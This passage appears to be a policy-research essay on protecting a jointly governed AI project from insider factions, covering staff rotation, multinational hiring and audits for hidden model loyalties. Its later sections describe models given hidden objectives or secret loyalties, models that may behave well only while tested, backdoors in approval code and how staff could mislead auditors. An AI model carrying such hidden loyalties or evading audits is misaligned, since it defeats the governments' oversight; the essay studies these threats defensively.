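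If the two teams can't agree, the governments must decide. In MacAskill's project, the United States or any four other founders could block a restart, so a team backed by one powerful government could turn a brief halt into a shutdown of several months. The governments could instead let the system restart automatically after three days unless they voted to keep it off, but then the same government could help a disloyal team outlast a justified halt by blocking that vote.

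Different rules for updates and complete shutdowns would make sense. If a team objects to an update, the old version can keep running until the governments decide. After a complete shutdown, the system should probably stay off unless people depend on it for their safety. If they do, the governments need a simpler backup so that neither team can pressure them by threatening a shutdown.

De Bruin's findings also suggest that the second team should have something to lose if the first takes over. If both work for the same contractor and expect to keep their jobs whoever wins, neither has much reason to resist the other. The governments should therefore hire the teams through separate companies, pay them directly and give each its own way into the data centres. Neither team should be able to cancel the other's access, because a dispute could then become a race to lock the other side out.

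Creating both teams at the start would be safer. An established team could easily see a new rival as its replacement, and Davis Lu began sabotaging Eaton's systems after a reorganisation reduced his role. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), which examines how dictators counterbalance the army without provoking it, draws on research suggesting that the timing of such measures is essential. If the governments have to add a team later, they should have their protected copies of the system in place before announcing the new team.

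## Whether rotating staff weakens a faction more than it weakens competence

The Mamluks became loyal to one another over years in the same barracks. Governments could try to keep engineers from forming such ties by rotating them to other posts, or out of the organisation, after a set time. A faction would have less time to build trust, but the engineers would also have less time to learn the system.

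### Why rotation should make collusion harder

Collusion usually trades a favour now for a reward later, and no court will enforce the bargain. An engineer might approve a colleague's change without reading it because she expects him to do the same for her next month. If he is about to rotate out, she has less reason to do it. Rotation also discourages engineers from hiding things, because a competent successor will soon take over the job and may find them.

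Staff rotation may not work as well as it sounds. Abbink (1999) points out in *Staff Rotation* that bribes have influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, although the bidders and the officials who vote have no continuing relationship. In laboratory games, anonymous strangers often trust and repay each other even when they play only once. Evidence from real offices is hard to get, because nobody can measure bribery reliably and governments usually introduce rotation after a scandal, when everybody is more careful anyway.

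### Abbink's bribery experiment

The economist Klaus Abbink therefore tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. The participants, mostly students, played 30 rounds as either a firm or an official, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round, the firm could pay a fee of two talers, the experiment's currency, to offer the official between one and nine more. The official received three times any amount she accepted. She then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and her 30 but took three from each of the 16 other participants.

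If the firm offers six talers and the official accepts and returns the favour, both end up with 48, more than the 36 each would get from an honest decision with no bribe. But if she takes the money and decides honestly, she gets 54 and the firm gets 28. A firm that expects this will offer nothing. If the two meet again every round, however, she has a reason to return the favour, because the firm can stop paying if she doesn't. Accepting a bribe also carries a 0.3% chance that both players lose everything they have earned.

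In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), Abbink gave 54 participants a random partner each round and compared them with 36 people from an earlier experiment who had kept the same partner throughout. With random partners, the average offer from firms to officials fell by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%, a fall of two-thirds, and those who received an offer were less likely to return the favour.

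Later experiments had broadly similar results. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of the bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger.

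The effects are large, but rotation may have a smaller effect on a team of engineers. Abbink's participants changed partners every round and couldn't tell whom they had met before. Two engineers on three-year terms might work together every day for a year or more, which is closer to having a fixed partner. The participants were also trading favours for money. Engineers who share a conviction don't need repayment, so rotation would weaken their ties less and might even spread the conviction to other teams.

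### Time to learn and time to conspire

If an engineer needs 18 months to master the system, she is fully competent for half of a three-year term and three-quarters of a six-year term. If the engineers start at different times, the same fractions of the team are fully competent on any given day.

The loss is greater for work that needs two people, so short terms weaken the two-person rule. If the project picks two engineers at random for a task, the chance that both have mastered the system is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, with six-year terms, but only 25% with three-year terms.

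A similar calculation applies to trust. Suppose two engineers need to work together for two years before either would risk suggesting something improper. With three-year terms, an engineer has a one in three chance of having served that long, so two colleagues have a one in nine chance of having worked together for two years. With six-year terms, the chance rises to four in nine. Cutting terms from six years to three therefore reduces the number of fully competent engineers by a third, but the number of pairs who trust each other enough to conspire by three-quarters.

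If the engineers need six months to trust each other, the same cut reduces the number of such pairs by only about 17%. In this example, shorter terms weaken a faction proportionally more than they weaken competence if trust takes longer than about 11 months to form. This comparison doesn't show which loss matters more, and it assumes that the engineers arrive as strangers, when many would already know each other.

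Shorter terms also give more people access. To have ten fully competent engineers at any time, the project needs 20 posts with three-year terms, but only 13 or 14 with six-year terms. Over 12 years, about 80 people would hold these posts under the shorter terms and about 27 under the longer ones. If each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance of hiring at least one disloyal engineer is 55% with the shorter terms and 24% with the longer ones. Shorter terms would therefore reduce the risk from factions but increase the risk from lone insiders.

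### Staff turnover in Brazilian schools

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied what happens when Brazilian towns suddenly replace many of their staff. They used close elections, in which luck largely decides whether a new party wins the mayor's office. New parties brought in new managers and ordinary employees across several public services. Where the party changed, test scores in town-controlled schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil to about the 47th or 48th percentile.

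Other local schools showed no such effect, which suggests that scores fell because of the town's control over staff and not because of something else that happens when a mayor's party changes. A 2023 replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results.

Planned rotation would probably do less harm than this. The Brazilian towns rushed to replace people, doing most of the hiring in the new party's first few months, according to *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, another paper by the same economists. Party loyalty may also have influenced who got the jobs, so the new staff may have been less able as well as less experienced. However, a town can find another qualified teacher much more easily than governments could find somebody to repair an AI system's approval check.

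### Transfers as a political instrument in India

Rotation also gives power to whoever decides who moves. In *Traveling Agents* (2012), Iyer and Mani followed 2,800 officers of the Indian Administrative Service, the country's top civil service, between 1980 and 2004. State politicians can't hire, dismiss or demote these officers, but they can transfer them. An officer had a 53% chance of being transferred each year. The average stay in a post was 16 months, although the official recommendation was three to five years.

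When a state got a new chief minister, the chance of a transfer rose by about five percentage points, mostly because of moves in the first four months. The increase is modest, and transfers were already frequent under British rule, so politics may not explain most of them. But the estimate covers only the effect of a new chief minister, not transfers that a sitting one orders for political reasons.

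Iyer and Mani argue that politicians' power to transfer officers lets officers get ahead either by becoming good at their jobs or by becoming loyal to a politician. In the state of Uttar Pradesh, officers were more likely to hold important posts if they belonged to the same caste as the chief minister's party base. Officers who could advance through loyalty had less reason to invest in skill. Still, roads and immunisation rates weren't clearly worse in districts with more transfers, so the evidence that politicians used transfers to control officers is stronger than the evidence that the public suffered. State governments clearly valued this power, since ten of them refused to guarantee district officers even two years in a post during consultations on a bill to limit transfers.

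In a joint AI project, the contractor's managers could move an engineer who had complained about them and call it routine rotation. To prevent this, the governments could set each engineer's departure date when she starts and allow an earlier move only if they jointly approve it. They should require the same approval for extensions, because managers could otherwise keep the engineers most loyal to them.

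### Term limits at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, has long limited the tenure of most of its professional staff. Its statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. IAEA's *Professional staff* describes a first contract of about three years and a normal maximum of seven. The agency limits tenure because it wants a steady supply of people with recent experience and wants member states to benefit from the expertise their nationals bring home. It doesn't give preventing collusion as a reason, so the policy is better evidence of what an organization loses through rotation than of whether rotation breaks up factions.

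The director general can exempt people from the limit, for example when an essential job needs continuity. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2012) found that 39.5% of professional staff had long-term contracts in October 2011, compared with 54% in the department responsible for inspections. The agency seems to have made the most exceptions where it most needed experience, but a faction there could also do more harm than in most other departments.

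The Joint Inspection Unit heard that some key employees had left without passing on essential information, which disrupted work, caused a loss of institutional memory and sometimes hurt the agency's reputation. The inspectors asked for better handovers but didn't question the policy itself. The agency had estimated that employing two people for seven years each would cost €76,000 less than employing one person for 14 years. An estimate like this can easily leave out the cost of mistakes that an experienced person would have avoided.

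Organisations also lose expertise when people stay until they retire. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 2005 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), warned that 38 of the IAEA's 75 senior inspectors and managers would retire within five years. The IAEA was also struggling to replace inspectors, since fewer than one in ten applicants in 2004 were well qualified. Twenty years later, retirement was still the larger cause of predictable departures. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) projected that 277 of its 1,136 regular professionals would retire within seven years, while 83 were already on their final fixed-term contracts. These figures understate the term limit's effect, because some people on earlier contracts will also reach the limit during those years.

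### Power moves to whoever stays

When most people leave after a few years, those who stay become more powerful. A new engineer who finds a strange exception in the approval check will ask whoever has been there longest, and she will have little basis for doubting the answer. If the governments rotated most engineers but exempted three because nobody else understood the check, those three could become the faction that rotation was supposed to prevent.

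Whoever grants exemptions from rotation also gains power. The Joint Inspection Unit was told about two equally competent IAEA employees whom the agency needed. One got a long-term contract and the other had to leave, without a convincing explanation. Under such a system, employees who want to stay have a strong reason to please the person who decides.

Knowledge can also move outside the staff. The IAEA engages consultants for limited periods and had 280 of them in June 2025. If an AI project rotated its employees but kept renewing the same suppliers' contracts, the suppliers would eventually know the system better than the people supervising them. AI tools that explain the code to each new engineer could similarly give more power to whoever controls the tools.

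The governments should be especially careful about rotating their own experts. If an expert leaves after two years and the engineers she supervises stay for ten, the engineers will have the same advantage in knowledge over her that Weber said officials have over politicians.

### Changing roles, changing teams and compulsory leave

Moving people between roles within the project is most useful against a staff veto. If four engineers have each maintained the approval check, none of them can gain leverage by being the only person who understands it. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, customs services use a related method, moving officials between offices at regular intervals. This separates officials from the traders they deal with. But engineers who only change roles within the project may still have lunch together, so a faction could easily survive. It could gain power if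 people kept their old access when they moved, because one member might eventually be able to write, approve and install an update alone. A reviewer should never review code she wrote in her previous role.

Rotating whole teams protects better against a group that makes itself indispensable. The US Navy gives each of its ballistic-missile submarines two alternating crews, mainly so that the submarines can spend more time at sea. Two engineering teams could take turns running an AI system for six months each. The governments would regularly see that the system can run without either team, and each team would have a chance to notice what the other had changed. But people within each team would stay together, so their ties would grow as strong as before. The project would also have to pay for a second team and give it access to the system.

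Compulsory leave works best against schemes that need constant attention. American bank regulators encourage banks to make employees in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year, so that somebody else does their work. An engineer who has been deleting alarms every morning can't do so while she is away, as long as the project also suspends her remote access. Leave can also expose a dangerous dependence on one person. When something broke while Terry Childs was away, his manager in San Francisco learned that only Childs could administer the network.

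Two weeks of compulsory leave is only about 4% of a year, so it reduces competence much less than a three-year term limit. It also does little to weaken a faction, since another member could cover for the absent one and the group would soon be back together. But the governments could choose the stand-in themselves, perhaps from a second team, and avoid staggering leave within a close-knit group just so that its members can cover for one another.

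### Backdoors that outlast their authors

None of these methods removes a backdoor that is already in place. Hidden code keeps working after its author changes jobs, and he may still be able to trigger it from outside. Fixed departure dates could encourage backdoors, because an engineer who knows when she will lose her access has time to prepare one. Davis Lu's hidden program at Eaton was designed to run when the company disabled his account.

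A successor may find the code, but she will be searching while still learning what normal code looks like in this system. If each successor has a 20% chance of finding it during her term, and they search independently, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of three in a row will find it. With three-year terms, that would take nine years. The chance would be lower if each successor accepted the previous engineer's explanation of the suspicious code.

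The governments could do more by cancelling all of an engineer's credentials when she leaves and rechecking the hashes of the running programs. Neither step would expose a backdoor in the approved source code or a secret loyalty in the model's weights, and either flaw would remain however often the staff changed.

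## Whether multinational staffing divides the staff or divides their loyalty

Governments that share an AI system could also try to prevent collusion by hiring engineers from different countries. An American and a Japanese engineer who were planning something improper might not dare tell a German colleague, in case she told her government. But an engineer who would report a plot to her government might also pass it secrets or take orders from it. Engineers without such a tie may have more in common with one another than with any government.

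The same loyalty to home therefore creates both the protection and the danger. Suppose five engineers are in a plot, and each independently has a 20% chance of telling her own government. The chance that at least one tells is about 67%. If weaker loyalty lowers each engineer's chance to 5%, the combined chance falls to about 23%. Governments that want their engineers to be completely independent will lose some of the protection they hoped to get from mixing nationalities.

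### The United Nations Secretariat

An early plan for the League of Nations would have divided its staff by country. Nine national secretaries, each with a national staff, would have taken turns serving the League's council. In his lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, UN Secretary-General Hammarskjöld (1961) credited the League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, with building a single international staff instead. The UN kept this principle. Article 100 of its Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits governments not to try to influence them.

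Hammarskjöld thought that the independence of UN staff depended on their career prospects as well as their duties. An official whom a government lends, or "seconds", for a year or two still depends on that government for his next job. Hammarskjöld welcomed some seconded officials but thought that the UN would struggle to stay independent if they made up more than about a third of its staff. Rotating engineers raises the same problem, because term limits like the IAEA's also send people home to look for work.

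The Soviet Union seconded its citizens to UN bodies as a matter of policy. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), nearly 800 worked there in 1984, and about a quarter of them were intelligence officers. Moscow nominated them, and Soviet diplomatic missions supervised and evaluated their work. They had to hand over their entire UN salaries and received a Soviet diplomat's pay plus 10%.

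The committee also describes a small incident in Geneva in 1978, when Swiss and French schoolchildren held a mock General Assembly in a UN building and voted to remove two of the Soviet Union's three seats. The Soviet ambassador demanded that the building's director stop the event, and the director explained that it didn't commit the UN to anything. The children found the doors locked anyway, because the Soviet official in charge of conference services had closed the event without consulting the director.

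American intelligence agencies prepared this account of their rival, so their estimate of the number of spies deserves some caution. Arkady Shevchenko, the senior Soviet official at the UN until he defected in 1978, broadly supported their account. The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N.* (1985) quotes his claim that every Soviet citizen who took the UN oath had to commit perjury. He was a defector, so his claim deserves caution too, but there is independent evidence in the case of Vladimir Yakimetz. The International Court of Justice records that his UN letter of appointment described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. He sought asylum in the United States in 1983, and the UN let his contract expire that December. The court later found no legal error in a tribunal's ruling against him. Other seconded staff could see that they risked losing their UN jobs if they broke with their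 governments.

The United States also put pressure on UN staff, through highly publicised investigations in 1952 and 1953 into the loyalty of Americans who worked there. Hammarskjöld said the UN had insisted that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected him would amount to taking instructions from that government. His account is generous to the UN, since his predecessor, Trygve Lie, had dismissed several Americans who refused to answer investigators' questions.

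Recruiting UN staff from many countries didn't necessarily mix them. Soviet staff in New York lived in one compound and mostly kept to themselves, according to *'Master Spy' Gives Newsletter at U.N. a New Slant on Events*. Some Western critics complained in 1961 that the rest of the staff were becoming more internationalist than the governments they served. Hammarskjöld reported this complaint to reject the critics' remedy, a return to national officials. If the critics were right, the UN had both a divided staff and divided loyalties.

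### Khrushchev's three-headed executive

In 1960, during a dispute over UN forces in the Congo, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the Secretary-General with a group. The group would have three members, representing the Western, Soviet and neutral camps, as the Macau Daily Times recounts. Khrushchev defended the plan before the United Nations on 3 October. Dag Hammarskjöld, then Secretary-General, quoted him as saying that there are neutral countries but "no neutral men".

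If all three had to agree on every step, any one camp could have blocked a decision the governments had already made. For example, if carrying out a decision takes ten steps and each of the three independently agrees to each step 98% of the time, the chance of completing it is only about 55%. An AI project with three chief engineers from rival blocs would have the same problem.

The UN never adopted Khrushchev's plan, but he had identified a real problem. Governments often agreed on a vague instruction and later disagreed about what it meant. The Security Council told Hammarskjöld to help the Congo's central government, which then split into rival groups with different foreign supporters. Hammarskjöld thought he still had a duty to act, and that officials can set aside their personal sympathies as judges do. He also consulted committees of the governments most involved, which reduced his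 discretion but didn't remove it.

Governments sharing an AI system could avoid putting their engineers in this position by agreeing beforehand what should happen in a deadlock, for example, that the last approved version keeps running.

### Comsat and Intelsat

At Intelsat, one member's company ran a system that many countries owned. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that a 1962 American law established Comsat, a private company with 15 directors, three of whom the president appointed. In 1964 Comsat became Intelsat's manager. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans.

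These voting rules protected the partners less against a manager who prepared the options they voted on. Comsat also represented the United States on the governing committee, so it was partly supervising itself. The other members negotiated an end to this arrangement. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 transferred management to Intelsat itself and capped the American share of the votes at 40%.

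The handover took until 1979, ten years after negotiations began, even though conditions were fairly favourable. The original agreements had required the members to renegotiate, and most committee decisions had been unanimous. Comsat had also hired other companies to develop the satellites, so whoever replaced it as manager didn't have to learn how to build them.

### Khan and the centrifuge designs

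A multinational project can also lose secrets to a country that isn't part of it. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to work together on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor to the project in 1972. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen designs and later led its enrichment programme.

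None of the three partners had sent Khan, so balancing the numbers of British, German and Dutch staff wouldn't have kept him out. Cooperation between countries gave him an opportunity, because the documents had to be translated and the translator would see the designs. In an AI project, a supplier's support engineer could easily end up with similar access, whatever the treaty said about the nationality of senior staff.

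A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and later said he had warned his superiors. Having colleagues of different nationalities watch one another therefore raised suspicion, but it achieved little because nobody stopped Khan in time. One famous theft is weak evidence for excluding foreigners, since many people have stolen secrets from their own countries.

### Inspectors whom governments can refuse

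Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, a government must consent to each inspector the agency assigns to its country, and it can withdraw that consent later. This reassures governments that fear a rival will use inspectors as spies. The fear has some basis. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted 69 Soviet citizens at the IAEA in 1984 and described Soviet staff there using their posts to collect Western technology.

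But a government can also use this right to remove good inspectors. In September 2023, days after Western governments had criticised Iran at the agency's board, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said they were about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran.

Refusals could do even more damage in a smaller profession. If 12 outside experts were able to review an AI system's approval check and each of nine governments could refuse one, only three might be left. The governments could instead share a limit of three refusals. They should also have to use these before a review starts, so that nobody can remove an expert who is close to finding something.

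### Why inspectors need other work

In 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal considered how to control nuclear technology internationally. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that inspection alone would fail, partly because of the difficulties inspectors would face. One type of enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank in countries that resented foreigners prying, and some governments would bribe or threaten the inspectors. Able experts would have "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

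*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority that would do the dangerous work itself, including mining uranium and designing and running reactors. Its staff would then know enough to recognise a new route to a bomb, and the work would attract scientists who wouldn't take or keep a job that was only policing. The report recommended recruiting them from many countries, partly to give each government a sense of close contact with the authority. Hammarskjöld later saw close ties between staff and their governments as more of a danger.

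Governments never created this authority, so nobody tested the argument. The IAEA's later trouble finding well-qualified inspectors is consistent with it, although the agency's limits on tenure may also have discouraged candidates.

The argument seems convincing for AI, because someone who stopped building systems would soon find it hard to judge them. But people who help build a system can also hide things in it, such as a backdoor in the approval check, which someone with read-only access to that check couldn't do. Governments might get much of the benefit by having their experts do original engineering on something else, such as tools that search models for hidden aims.

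### Engineers from an existing company

The draft treaty that Forethought published with MacAskill's proposal says that the AI shouldn't be loyal to any single country, but it has no similar rule for the engineers. The company the founders hired would probably supply most of the engineers, who might well come from many countries. But if the company was American, an order from the US government to its managers could matter more than the engineers' nationalities.

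Such a company would also be harder to replace than Comsat, because it would develop the technology as well as manage it. The treaty is interim, and the permanent arrangements might not come until five years after the project develops AGI or until 2045, whichever is sooner. The founders could vote to change contractors before then, but Intelsat's experience suggests that they should prepare a replacement from the first day.

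Other governments would have some influence over the engineers too. MacAskill suggests that these governments could press the United States to share control by threatening to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. A founding government could make a similar threat after the joint project had begun. If three of the five people who could repair the approval check were British, Britain could recall them and gain a veto that the treaty didn't give it.

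The governments could reduce these risks by directly employing the small team that runs the authorization machinery and leaving the company to train the model. These engineers could owe all the founders a duty like the one in Article 100. Guaranteed pay after leaving would protect engineers who refuse an order and also make it harder for their home governments to pressure them.

### National quotas

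A quota would stop one country from filling every post, but it might force the project to hire weaker engineers. Suppose the project has 36 posts, four for each founder, and there are 100 suitable candidates: 70 Americans, 10 Britons and 20 from the other seven countries. Those seven countries have 28 posts to fill, so at least eight will stay empty or go to less able people. The UN Charter gives competence priority over geography for this reason.

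Quotas can also lead governments to treat particular jobs as their property, as ministries in Moscow did with some UN posts, according to the Senate committee. The committee says the Soviet Union also deliberately stayed below its expected share of UN staff, which gave it a stronger claim when a job it wanted became free. An AI project could prevent some of this by refusing nominations from governments and never giving a sensitive post to two people of the same nationality in a row.

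A nationality quota needn't increase the number of people with access to secrets, but it does guarantee that every participating government has citizens on the staff whom it can pressure, unless their jobs and later careers are protected from that government.

### Mixed pairs

The project could require two people of different nationalities for each sensitive task. If it instead paired people at random from a large team that was 60% American, both would be American about 36% of the time. Mixed pairs would make it harder for the US government to have its citizens carry out such a task secretly, but they would offer much less protection against a faction whose members came from several countries.

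Governments can also work together. Five of MacAskill's nine founding countries belong to the Five Eyes, whose members already share intelligence, so a British engineer and an Australian one may not be very independent of each other. For the most sensitive tasks, the rule could require one person from outside the Five Eyes.

Mixed pairs need fewer experts than equal quotas, but finding enough could still be a problem. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five people. If Americans filled one position in each pair, the project would need at least five people from other countries who could do the work. Mixed pairs would also make it hard to keep a secret within one country, since every sensitive task would involve people from at least two.

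Either engineer's government might try to stop a task by telling her to refuse. The project should therefore be free to replace her with someone from any other suitable country. If her replacement had to share her nationality, her government could block the task by giving all its citizens the same order.

### Parallel national teams

Separate national teams, like the five that checked an update in the earlier example, make use of national loyalty. If each team checked the whole system, none of its members would have to pretend to be neutral. An American team would have good reason to look for changes that favoured Britain, and a British team would have good reason to look for changes that favoured America. A team that reported a fault should have to show it to the others before it could delay an update.

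Nine separate teams of 15 would need 135 experts. If each expert had a 1% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 74%. For a single team of 20, it would be 18%. Using three teams of 15 would reduce the chance to about 36%, but some governments would then have to share a team with partners they didn't entirely trust.

The teams could check the authorization machinery without copies of the model's weights, which would make many leaks less serious. To look for a secret loyalty, they would need to study the model itself, which they could do on supervised machines inside a data centre.

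Parallel teams are probably the best of these options against a faction among the operating staff, because the people checking the faction's work wouldn't work with its members every day. Mixed pairs are cheaper and offer better protection while a task is under way. Quotas would add little security to a project that had both, though the smaller founders might refuse to join without quotas.

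## Whether auditors can find what the staff have hidden

Experts from nine countries could check every line of the authorization software and still miss a problem in the AI model behind it. A backdoor in the approval check is code that another engineer can read, but a secret loyalty is part of the model's weights, which nobody can read in this way. Auditors have to look for it indirectly, by testing the model's behaviour, measuring its internal activity while it answers, and examining the data and records from its training.

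### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues' 2026 paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, reserves the term "secret loyalty" for loyalties that somebody instilled on purpose and kept undisclosed. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, counts auditors, users and "other affected parties" among the people who don't know about the loyalty. A joint project's model that was deliberately built to favour the United States would therefore have a secret loyalty if the other founders didn't know, even if American officials did.

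Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties by how often they activate and how freely the model acts on them. A narrow loyalty might trigger one fixed action in response to a single phrase, while a model with a broad one would look for ways to help its beneficiary in every conversation and choose its own methods. Banerjee and Aarne call the narrow kind a basic backdoor and keep the term "secret loyalty" for models that need no particular trigger. They treat sabotage separately because it makes the model worse at its work, which ordinary performance tests catch fairly easily. A secretly loyal model might do no worse on those tests.

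The definition of a secret loyalty depends on intent, which an auditor can't see in a model. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 could watch it look up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty, but an auditor who had only the model couldn't have known that. Governments that found something similar in their own system would need the training records to learn whether an engineer had put it there on purpose.

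### Four teams and one hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues reported an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the hidden objective of doing whatever the automated graders used in AI training would score highly, even where those graders were mistaken. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

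*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to show how much. The team that failed may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

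Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave the same task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They reported that a single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

### Detection rates in 2026

For AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models rarely disclosed the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only converse with the model, its guesses included the right answer 35.5% of the time. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied passages for the model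 under investigation to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%. Because every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent could guess ten times, these results don't include a false-alarm rate.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) examines loyalty to a particular politician, which is closer to what governments would fear. The auditors could study only what the models wrote. Using five fixed techniques, they found nothing unless they already knew who the beneficiary was. When they knew, each technique succeeded in 0 to 17% of attempts, depending on the model. The same techniques produced no confirmed false alarms on ordinary models. But when a more thorough automated audit started with both the beneficiary and the circumstances that activated the loyalty, ordinary models sometimes looked loyal too, the smallest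 in 70% of audits.

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked an AI model to rate 100 random transcripts from a set in which one in eight was harmful. It gave seven the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. When only one in 32 was harmful, it gave three the highest rating, and one of those was harmful.

These are tiny samples, and the method would be harder to use on a leading model's training data. The 250 malicious documents in Banerjee and Aarne's example would be almost impossible to find by sampling in a set of a billion. If auditors screened every document instead and wrongly flagged one harmless document in 10,000, they would have 100,000 false alarms to investigate.

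*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on five models. A human working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and a disloyal engineer would presumably take more care.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of lying. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying, so their answers could not show which. The probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

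An auditor using a lie detector must ask about a specific goal. If she asks about 40 possible beneficiaries, and errors are independent, a model with no hidden loyalty has about a 70% chance of raising at least one false alarm. She could investigate each alarm further, so the method would still be a good way to narrow down the suspects. But a lie detector can't catch a false denial that the model believes, and *Did you lie?* (2026) warns that a model with a hidden objective may be unable to introspect about it.

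Auditors can also briefly train a copy of the model on overt examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small part of the copy. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster than an ordinary one. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this method to tell seven AuditBench models from a clean one. Their examples only had to be on a related topic, so an auditor wouldn't need to guess the exact behaviour. However, they chose models that showed their hidden behaviour fairly clearly, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested the method in a realistic audit.

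### Applying these results to frontier models

Most of these experiments used fairly small models to which researchers had recently added one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such additions may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges gradually during training. The most capable models may also recognise a test and behave well until it ends. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes worked better on larger models, so some methods may improve along with the models.

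None of the experiments measured how often auditors would find a well-hidden loyalty in a leading company's newest model. If the true rate were as low as AuditBench's 22% for the hardest models, passing an audit would be weak evidence that a model had no secret loyalty. For example, if one model in 100 had a secret loyalty, passing would lower a model's chance of having one only from 1% to about 0.8%. Failing would be much stronger evidence that a model had one, provided that false alarms were rare.

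### What auditors need from the staff

An auditor needs several kinds of access, and the operating staff control nearly all of them.

| What the auditor needs | What she can do with it | How disloyal staff could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Measure internal activity and test copies of the model freely | Give her a different version from the one in use |
| The training data | Look for suspicious documents | Leave some of it out |
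| The training code and settings | Repeat parts of the training | Give her code that differs from what they ran |
| The change history and earlier versions | See who changed what, and compare the model with its predecessors | Edit the log or supply a false earlier version |
| Examples of real use | Write tests that look like ordinary work | Choose unrepresentative examples |

Goyal and colleagues found that the value of each resource depends on the task. In one experiment, an auditor had to work out whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one. Access to the model's internals was decisive in this task. The models were small and simple, but an auditor who works through the staff would have to worry about this kind of deception. For detecting lies, some internal access was crucial, but more didn't always help.

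Instructions, tools and code from a model's actual use can help even an auditor who only talks to the model. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent this material, and a score for how closely its tests resembled real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tests were still fairly easy to tell from real work, and the developer had to provide the material.

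Developers have so far tightly controlled access after serious incidents. When three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they could address only seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

An auditor can compare hashes to check that she has the same weights as the data centres. Nobody made the equivalent check on the lottery machines. Training data and earlier versions of the model are harder to check afterwards, because a hash helps only if somebody outside the staff recorded it at the time. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model with an earlier version to detect whether somebody has removed its safety refusals. Staff could defeat this audit by supplying a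 false earlier version.

### A project with no rivals

Even with complete access, auditors might miss what the staff had hidden if a joint project were far ahead of everyone else. Nearly everyone who understood its methods would work for it, so outsiders would be judging a kind of model they had never built. They would also need AI systems to do much of the work, since a few people can't read millions of documents, and the most capable systems would belong to the project. If an insider had given those systems a secret loyalty, the governments would be relying on compromised systems to detect it, and newer systems might inherit it, as Forethought warns.

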